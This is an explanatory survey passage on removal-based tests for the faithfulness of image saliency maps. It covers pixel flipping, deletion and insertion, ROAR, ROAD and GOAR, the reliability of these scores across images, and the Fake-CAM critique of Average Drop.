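Bach and colleagues first did this with images whose pixels could take only two values. They removed a pixel by switching it to the other value, so the test became known as pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted it to colour photographs. They filled patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, in most-relevant-first order. If $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ removals and $L$ is the total number of removals, their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

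$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)})\big]$$

They average this over many photographs. A larger area is better, because it means that the score fell early and far.

The three-region classifier from the section on LIME shows how the area depends on the order. Region 1 adds 0.6 to the classifier's score, and regions 2 and 3 add 0.2 only when both are visible.

| Order of removal | Score at the start | After one removal | After two | After three | Area |
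|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

In the top row, the drops from the starting score are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.55.

The area depends only on how a map ranks the regions, so the test can't check the sizes of the numbers in the map. LIME with a very wide kernel gives the three regions 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and LIME with a very narrow kernel gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both maps get an area of 0.55, even though the value for region 2 is twice as large in the second map.

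Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and removed 100 patches from each photograph, or 15.7% of its pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the researchers had developed, had the largest area on all three collections, followed by the deconvnet. On one collection of scenes, ranking patches by their gradients did worse than ranking them at random. The classifier had learned from a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its gradients are less reliable on unfamiliar images.

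They also acknowledge that gradients measure something slightly different from what this test measures, so a gradient map can do badly here and still describe local sensitivity correctly.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests that Telnoff and colleagues applied to LIME. In the original version, deletion sets pixels to a constant value, and insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph rather than a black image. As before, a good explanation has a low deletion result and a high insertion result.

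If both tests used the same replacement value, insertion would give the same scores as removing the least relevant regions first, but in reverse order. In the example, the score starts at 0.1 and becomes 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 as regions 1, 2 and 3 are restored in turn, which is the bottom row of the table in reverse.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacement values for insertion and deletion because each kind of removal can introduce false evidence. If an oval patch of the photograph appears on a plain background, the classifier may take it for a balloon. A blurred background makes this less likely because it creates fewer sharp edges. But blurring works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues also report that starting from a blurred image raised every method's insertion score, but this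 doesn't show that the scores are more accurate.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE did best on both tests:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE probably had an advantage in the deletion test because it also works by blacking out parts of the image. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, warn that the many methods that define importance relative to a baseline may score lower when a test uses a different replacement value, because the test then measures something else. It is therefore hard to find a replacement value that neither favours nor penalises a method.

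The tests also favour maps of certain shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion rewards sharp maps and insertion rewards more spread-out ones. It recommends deletion, arguing that the early steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. The method it introduces also does best on deletion. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) objects that both tests reward maps that pick out the few most sensitive pixels, which puts explanations that give one value to a whole part of a bird at a disadvantage.

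*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) searches directly for the map with the best insertion result. A high result then shows that the restored pixels are enough to raise the class probability, given one starting image, one way of masking and one step size. It does not show how the network arrives at that probability.

### Images with holes

A photograph with grey or black holes is out of distribution for a classifier trained only on complete photographs. Its score may fall because the evidence is gone or because the holes are unfamiliar, and the curve doesn't distinguish between the two. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached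 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there.

How much the holes matter depends on the replacement value. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four ways of removing patches from breast scans. Two used black and white values far outside the range of real scans, and a third used the darkest value in each scan. The last, attention masking, needs no replacement value because it excludes a patch from the transformer's attention calculation. The table gives the deletion results, where lower is better:

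| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random ranking does about as well as any explanation method and slightly better than HiResCAM. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than random. The paper attributes poor separation to fixed replacement values in general, but in its own results, filling with the darkest value separates Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking does, so the problem seems to come mainly from extreme values. Attention masking is also available only for transformers, and if the transformer was trained on complete scans, inputs with missing patches still differ from its training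 data.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which lets the classifier get used to the holes:

1. Train a classifier and compute an explanation map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
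4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map highlights the informative pixels, the new networks should classify images poorly. A random ranking of the pixels and an edge detector serve as controls, since neither uses the classifier.

The experiment covered 18 importance estimators on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). It also included a version that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the others. In total there were 540 altered datasets, with five ResNet-50s trained on each. The table gives the average accuracy after removing the highest-ranked 90% of pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method.

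| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients | 69.8% | 82.9% | 64.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
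| VarGrad of gradients | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal, except that Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy by up to 1.6 points more when 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad often made the results worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why. They noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

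*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says ROAR takes a lot of computation but is among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it controls for the change in distribution. Retraining does deal with that change, but it creates other problems.

### A different network from the one explained

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks rather than the network that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. When accuracy doesn't fall, the map may be wrong, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image. For instance, a classifier might use only the water to the left of the pier. A faithful map would mark that side, but a retrained network would learn to use the water on the right, so the map would score poorly even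 though it was correct.

Hooker and colleagues supported retraining with an artificial example in which the original and retrained models behave very differently. The example has 16 features and a label that depends on a hidden number $z$. Four features contain a trace of $z$, and all 16 contain the same noise in different amounts. They trained a linear classifier and removed the 12 features without $z$ first, an order they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until those 12 features were gone, so ROAR correctly rated the ranking as bad.

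But the 12 features are suppressors, like the patch that shows only sun glare. A linear classifier fitted to all 16 features generally gives the suppressors non-zero weights because they help cancel the noise in the other four. Removing them without retraining therefore disrupts the classifier's calculation, which explains the fall in that test. A retrained classifier learns another way to cancel the noise. In this example, the test without retraining measures what the classifier uses, while ROAR measures the information left in the data.

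*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses the same artificial data and ranks the features by the linear model's own weights. Those weights describe the model's sensitivity exactly, yet they got a worse ROAR result than the ideal order. The paper therefore proposes Recursive ROAR, which removes a tenth of the input, retrains the model, computes new maps from the retrained model and then removes the next tenth. With this method, the weights did as well as the ideal order.

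The recursive method was developed for text, where redundancy is easy to see. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", deleting "great" leaves "liked", which still shows that the review is positive. Maps recomputed after the deletion would then pick out "liked". On one set of medical records, gradients did better than random only in the recursive version. However, after the first step the maps explain the retrained models, so the test is even further removed from the model the user wanted to understand.

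Redundancy alone doesn't explain why the highest-ranked pixels were less useful to the new networks than random ones. Cai and colleagues partly attribute this to negative values. ROAR removes pixels from the most positive to the most negative, so it leaves the pixels that count most strongly against the class until last. These pixels can carry a lot of information about the label.

Some pixels with negative values support the class. Suppose three classes have equal logits, and a patch raises the logit for "boat" by 0.5 and the logit for "aeroplane" by 2. The probability of "boat" falls from 0.33 to 0.16, so a saliency map based on that probability gives the patch a negative value. If ROAR leaves the patch in the image, a retrained network can use it to recognise boats.

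Ranking pixels by absolute value removes this problem. In an example from Cai and colleagues, removing the pixels Integrated Gradients ranked highest this way left accuracy about 6% lower than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues had already tried squaring each value, which gives the same ranking, and found that the three basic methods became slightly better than random. So the sign may explain why those methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

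Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and retrain only the network's final layer. The hidden layers stay as they were in the network being explained, and a good map should preserve the pixels they respond to. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than keeping the pixels and retraining the whole network.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

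Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes themselves. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of the picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can then answer correctly every time from the hole's position, so the good map gets the worst possible result.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage and analyse it with mutual information. The mutual information $I(A; B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after replacement, then

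$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which the test is meant to measure, and the second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If the holes have an easily recognised colour, the image already reveals the whole mask, so the last term is zero and the information in the shape counts in full.

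Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values, to find out how much class information the masks contain. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A second small network, trained to spot which pixels had been filled with the mean colour, made almost no mistakes. A network retrained under ROAR could therefore classify images accurately while using hardly any information from the remaining pixels.

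Leakage can also give a useless map a good score. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, higher accuracy means a better score. A map could mark the top of the image for one class and the bottom for another, regardless of which pixels matter. The retrained network would then identify the class perfectly from the position of the removed region.

One way to avoid leakage is to hide pixels at random during training. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes EVAL-X as training a single substitute network on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. That network gets used to holes in the images but can't learn to associate their shape with a class. But it is still a different network from the one the maps explain.

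### Estimating pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues instead changed the replacement value. In their test, ROAD (remove and debias), each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the three neighbours on the right of a missing pixel have the value 1 and the other five have the value 0, the missing pixel is estimated as $1/6 + 2/12 = 1/3$. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the equation for each one includes its missing neighbours, so a computer solves the equations together. Adding a little random noise prevents a network from recognising estimated pixels by their exact averages.

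The choice of replacement colour affects accuracy even when the same pixels are removed. After the top 10% of pixels according to SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients were replaced, the original network's accuracy was 44% with the mean colour and 68% with estimates from neighbouring pixels. For retrained networks, the mean colour gave the higher accuracy, 75% compared with 70%, because they had learned to use the pattern of removed pixels, which a flat colour makes easier to see. The original network had never seen images altered this way, so the flat colour lowered its accuracy more.

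Rong and colleagues then ranked eight explanation methods under both removal orders and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. On CIFAR-10, the correlation rose from −0.01 when removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour to 0.61 when they were replaced with estimates from neighbouring pixels. With the mean colour, SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients was the worst of the Integrated Gradients family when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were removed first. With estimates from neighbouring pixels, it was the best of the family in both orders.

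Retrained and original networks also began to rank the methods alike, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining from their test, ROAD. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Because ROAD doesn't retrain, it also tests the network that the maps are supposed to explain.

They repeated the comparison on Food-101, with less convincing results:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, neighbours | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, neighbours |
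|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results on both datasets support skipping retraining. But on Food-101, ROAD used as recommended, without retraining, produced rankings that did not agree between the two removal orders, and replacing pixels with the mean colour did better. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' results were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) still used ROAD in both orders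 to compare maps for vision transformers.

Neural networks can produce more realistic replacements for the removed pixels, but Rong and colleagues found that theirs sometimes invented content, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and left artefacts when most of the picture was missing. These changes could add new evidence for or against a class.

Park and colleagues object that ROAR and ROAD either keep each pixel intact or remove it completely. If two pixels each contain enough information to identify the class, accuracy falls only when both are gone, so a map that gives them values of 1 and 2 gets the same result as one that gives them 2 and 1. Their alternative, GOAR, subtracts the map from the image in gradual steps, uses a diffusion model to make the result look natural again, and retrains the classifier. This suits maps whose values describe a change in brightness or colour, but it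 is harder to justify for Grad-CAM, which only marks locations.

### Blurring the map improves the result

ROAR and ROAD scores also depend on how compact the removed area is. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two rankings unrelated to any classifier. One removed pixels at random, and the other removed a single randomly placed rectangle.

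| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can largely reconstruct scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not the middle of a large hole. The same is true of ROAD, which estimates removed pixels from their neighbours. Its estimates nearly restore an isolated pixel but fill a large gap with a featureless blur. With 90% of the pixels removed, the random rectangle lowered accuracy about as much as the best method did on Hooker and colleagues' own bird photographs, although the two experiments used different image collections and training.

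Song and colleagues then blurred ordinary explanation maps slightly before the test, using either a Gaussian filter or a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby. They compared accuracy with and without the filter for nine kinds of map on three datasets, with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed. That makes 81 comparisons for each filter and test.

| Test | Gaussian filter improved the result | Maximum filter improved the result |
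|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The filters see only the finished map. They have no access to the photograph or the classifier, so they can't add anything about how the classifier works. A result called the data processing inequality makes this precise. If $A$ is the map, $k(A)$ the blurred map, $X$ the photograph, and $Z$ stands for the classifier and the explanation method, then

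$$I(Z; k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which the ROAR result improves even though the map loses all its information about the classifier. Each image has two pixels, and its label is the value of the first. The original map marks the first or second pixel, depending on the classifier. When it marks the second, the first stays in the image, and a retrained network can read the label from it. If a filter makes every map mark the first pixel, removing the marked pixel always removes the label, so the ROAR result improves, but the map is now the same for every classifier.

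The inequality doesn't prove that a blurred map is a worse explanation, because blurring can remove noise as well as information, and the blurred map may rank regions more accurately. The counts also don't show how large each improvement was, and some were small. The comparison of random pixels with random rectangles is stronger evidence of a bias, because neither contained any information about a classifier that blurring could uncover.

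Smoothness was also closely tied to the result among unblurred maps. Song and colleagues measured it by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, which is low for a smooth map. A linear fit between total variation and ROAR accuracy accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Grad-CAM was the only method that did not benefit from filtering, probably because its enlarged maps are already smooth.

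This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the methods that Hooker and colleagues saw removing whole objects. Their experiment on keeping only the highlighted pixels adds to the doubt. New networks trained on only the tenth of each ImageNet photograph that VarGrad ranked highest reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for a random tenth. Yet VarGrad had the best result on ImageNet when its top pixels were removed. Compact masks would produce both results, since a connected area reveals less of a picture than the same number of scattered pixels.

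Scattered random pixels are therefore too weak a control for a method with smooth maps. A map from another photograph would be a fairer control, because it would be about equally smooth without describing the photograph under test. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR results. Researchers still use the test to argue that new methods are better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% after half the pixels were removed, lower than for any competing method. That figure alone doesn't show whether the method found the pixels that the classifier uses or produced more compact masks.

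## Whether removal scores agree with one another

Researchers rank explanation methods by their removal scores, so the quality of those scores matters. It is hard to check because there are no correct answers to compare the scores with, a problem psychologists also face with personality tests. Psychologists distinguish a test's validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). A test must be reliable to be valid, but it can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) applied this distinction to removal scores.

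### Agreement between images

The researchers trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and a version of SHAP for deep networks. They used an edge detector as a control. To score the maps, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, starting with either the most or the least relevant. They filled these pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours. For another measure, they replaced one pixel at a time and correlated the fall in the classifier's score with the map's value for that pixel.

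In their analogy, each image is a judge who ranks the methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judges agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give about 0.

A case with only two methods gives a feel for the values in between. Suppose one method wins on a share $p$ of a large number of images. Two images picked at random then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while chance would give 1/2, so

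$$\alpha = 1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

Researchers often call judges unreliable when alpha is below 0.65. When two methods are compared, one must beat the other on 90% of the images for alpha to reach that level. An alpha of 0.48 corresponds to 85%, and 0.13 to 68%.

Tomsett and colleagues found these values, with 100 pixels replaced for the two removal orders:

| Score | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
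|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-relevant-first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least-relevant-first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low fairly consistently across images. An average ranking is therefore a poor guide to which map to believe for a new photograph.

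A score that ranks methods differently from image to image may still be a good guide to the average. With 10,000 images, the uncertainty in the average scores was tiny, and a method that wins on 68% of images is clearly ahead overall. Low agreement also doesn't prove that the score is faulty, because one method may really explain frogs better and another may explain ships better. Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores depended on the class. They stress that they studied only one network, so their results show that removal scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

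The classifier affects alpha. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, suspected that partly masked images make networks behave erratically. They trained networks on five image collections, with and without masked images in the training data, and compared eight scores for 12 explanation methods. Their main variant also used a training objective that puts less weight on easy examples. Alpha rose by about 0.07 on average. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. Unfamiliar images seem to cause some of the inconsistency. As with ROAR, though, the more consistent ranking is for a different network from the one the user started with.

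### Reversing the order and changing the fill

The two removal orders produced nearly opposite rankings of the explanation methods in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best if they were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, so those areas are replaced first, and painting them a flat colour removes little that the classifier could use.

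Negative values also contributed to the reversal. Least-relevant-first removal starts with the pixels that supposedly count most against the class, so the classifier's score should rise. But the classifier was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its score could hardly rise on those images. The methods with negative values did worse than random on the full set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the classifier's confidence was at most 80%.

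Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores across images. For SHAP, the areas for the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. A large area is good in one order and bad in the other, so if they correlated the raw areas, this positive value means that the two tests disagree about which maps are good. The correlation probably arises because some images lose their class easily, whichever pixels are removed first. Even with the same order, scores using the mean colour and scores using random colours had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

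*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the replacement value matters even for a linear classifier. Setting pixels to zero favours gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, while adding random noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Ranking by the effect of removal gives a different order from ranking by local sensitivity, as with the two investments in the first section, and neither ranking is wrong.

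Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement value. The insertion ranking changed much less across 11 replacement values. But 80% of the insertion result came from steps at which the image was still far out of distribution, while 80% of the deletion result came from more familiar images. They suggest that the maps that score best on insertion are those that make the image look familiar again soonest. If so, the insertion rankings are similar because the same distortion affects them all.

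One proposed remedy combines the two removal orders in one score. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) reports that this gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of replacing pixels. When Picard and colleagues tried it with more explanation methods and other replacement values, the rankings still changed somewhat.

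### Seven methods on breast scans

In the breast-scan experiment in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Grad-CAM and a random order had nearly the same deletion scores when patches were blacked out (0.347 and 0.355), but clearly different scores with attention masking (0.336 and 0.512). The number of classes may explain the near tie. The transformer assigns each scan to one of three classes (no lesion, benign or malignant), so an uninformed guess has a probability of 1/3. If blacking out the first few patches, whichever they are, brings the predicted probability to that level, every order scores about 0.34 to 0.36.

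Attention masking works on the match value $s_{ij}$ that a transformer computes between tokens $i$ and $j$ before it turns these values into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for a removed patch $j$ makes its weight zero, and the other weights increase so that they still sum to 1. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

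The paper emphasises that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement, but changes in the order of the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, are within the uncertainty. Their scores differ by at most 0.01 under any of the four replacements, while the 95% intervals extend up to about 0.02 either way, so the results don't show which is better. Both were ahead of the other three class-specific methods (Grad-SAM, GMAR and HiResCAM) under every replacement, though only narrowly with black patches.

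Averaging the maps over all classes, which allows a comparison with attention maps, affected the methods differently. These are the deletion results with attention masking:

| Method | Map for one class | Same map for all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
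| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

With averaging, Grad-CAM fell from joint first place to little better than random, though the averaged versions also used absolute gradients, which may explain part of the change. Deletion tracks the probability of one class, so a map made for that class has an advantage. That advantage is a merit for a doctor who asks "why malignant?", but it is weak evidence of which method better describes what the network attends to in general.

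The transformer was right on only 57% of the 116 test cases. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should describe a weak classifier as accurately as a strong one. But the researchers acknowledge that the ranking may differ for stronger models.

### A score that an empty explanation wins

Average Drop is common in papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives. It multiplies the photograph by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, so that only the highlighted parts stay visible. If $y$ is the classifier's score for the full photograph and $o$ its score for the masked one, the drop is

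$$100 \times \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as a 25% drop, and a lower average is better. Average Increase is the percentage of photographs for which the score rises, so a higher value is better.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, exposed a flaw in both with a map they called Fake-CAM. It has the value 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. The masked photograph is almost identical to the original, and the map explains nothing. These are the results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs:

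| Map | Average Drop | Average Increase | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.5 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks tested and the best Average Increase on four of them. It scores poorly on deletion, but its insertion score on VGG-16 is much better than Grad-CAM's.

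Average Drop had an alpha of 0.61 in Gomez and Mouchère's experiment on cars. Its rankings were far more consistent across photographs than those of most removal scores in Tomsett and colleagues' study, but an empty map can get the best score. Other kinds of score have the same weakness. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used mosaics of four photographs and measured how much of a map's positive value fell on the photographs of the right class. Alpha reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and cars, but they point out that a map could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel.

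Poppi and colleagues' remedy combines Average Drop with two other measures. One penalises maps that highlight a large area, and the other checks that the map stays the same when the method explains the masked photograph. Fake-CAM scores almost zero on the combination. But a method that always highlighted the same central disc would pass the consistency check perfectly, and might do well overall on photographs with centred objects. The area penalty would also lower the score of a map that correctly highlighted the water around a boat.

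Average Gain measures the size of increases in score, rather than their frequency. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, prefer it because it detects Fake-CAM. In their results for one network, Grad-CAM's class maps had an Average Drop of 0.6% and an Average Increase of 46%, much like Fake-CAM on VGG-16. Their Average Gain was only 0.65%, compared with 13.6% for the method proposed in *SL-CBM*, so the Grad-CAM maps may have left most of the picture visible. *SVD-Fusion CAM* omits Average Drop and Average Increase because of the flaw that Fake-CAM exposes.

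### Why this class rather than that one

In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (2025), Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns conclude from a series of experiments that existing evaluations rest on unstated assumptions and don't compare maps fairly. They add that the maps show too little about how a network relates one class to another.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* tries to score how much a region helps to tell one class from another. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "sports car" and 0.3 for "convertible". Covering the wheels lowers these to 0.5 and 0.2, while covering the open top changes them to 0.7 and 0.2. Deletion scores the two regions equally for "convertible", because covering either one lowers that probability by 0.1. But only the open top helps to tell the classes apart, because covering it widens the lead of "sports car"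 from 0.3 to 0.5, while covering the wheels leaves the lead at 0.3.

The paper's contrastive score measures this lead. It takes a map of the pixels that favour class $B$ over the predicted class $A$, blacks out the top 10 to 90% of them in steps, and computes the area under

$$p_A(x_k) - p_B(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the photograph after step $k$ and $p$ is the probability of the class. Three further scores deal with groups of classes, as in "why a car?", "why a sports car and not another car?" and "why a car and not a truck?".

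So far the new scores have hardly changed the ranking. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they rank five methods in the same order as ordinary deletion, apart from two swaps between adjacent methods. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that three of the paper's four researchers had helped to develop, came first on all of them.

That method came only third on an older contrastive score, CDROP. The paper treats this as a sign that CDROP is faulty, partly because the method's maps look focused and contrastive. CDROP may well have faults, since it multiplies the two probabilities and so penalises a map when class $B$ starts with a low probability. But rejecting a score because it ranks good-looking maps too low makes the test depend on how plausible the maps look, which it was designed to avoid.

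### Poor measurements or several properties

Scores may disagree because they measure one property badly, or because they measure several different properties that are all called faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) leans towards the second explanation. It separates disputes about what faithfulness is, how to specify it for a particular use, and how to measure it once specified. The paper argues that the disagreement is mostly about specification, because the general requirement that an explanation reflect the model is incomplete until someone fills in the details. If the scores were only imperfect measures of an agreed quantity, researchers could resolve the disagreement by checking whether the scores converge.

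Some removal scores disagree because they measure different properties, and others disagree because a measurement is faulty. Picard and colleagues' linear classifier is a clear case of the first kind, since a user could sensibly want to know either the effect of removing a pixel or the effect of changing it slightly. Finding the relevant pixels and finding the irrelevant ones are also different abilities, as are explaining one class and comparing two. The measurement is at fault when patches far darker than any real scan make Grad-CAM look no better than a random order, because users don't consult a map to learn how a network reacts to such patches. Average Drop is also at fault, because it ranks Fake-CAM first, and Fake-CAM is not the most faithful method in any sensible meaning of the word.

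*DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that classify and read documents, found strong correlations among five faithfulness scores, while two others, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. Scores that mask the input in similar ways can share the same distortion, so agreement among them should not be treated as independent confirmation.

### What to ask of a published ranking

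*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several scores and reporting where they disagree. This helps only if researchers also state what each score measures, including whether the maps and the score refer to one class, a comparison of classes or neither.

A paper should report results for both removal orders and at least two replacement values, because a researcher who can choose which to report can pick the combination that favours a new method. It should also report how a random order, an edge detector and a map like Fake-CAM score under the same conditions. If any of these does as well as the real methods, the score can't support a ranking of those methods.

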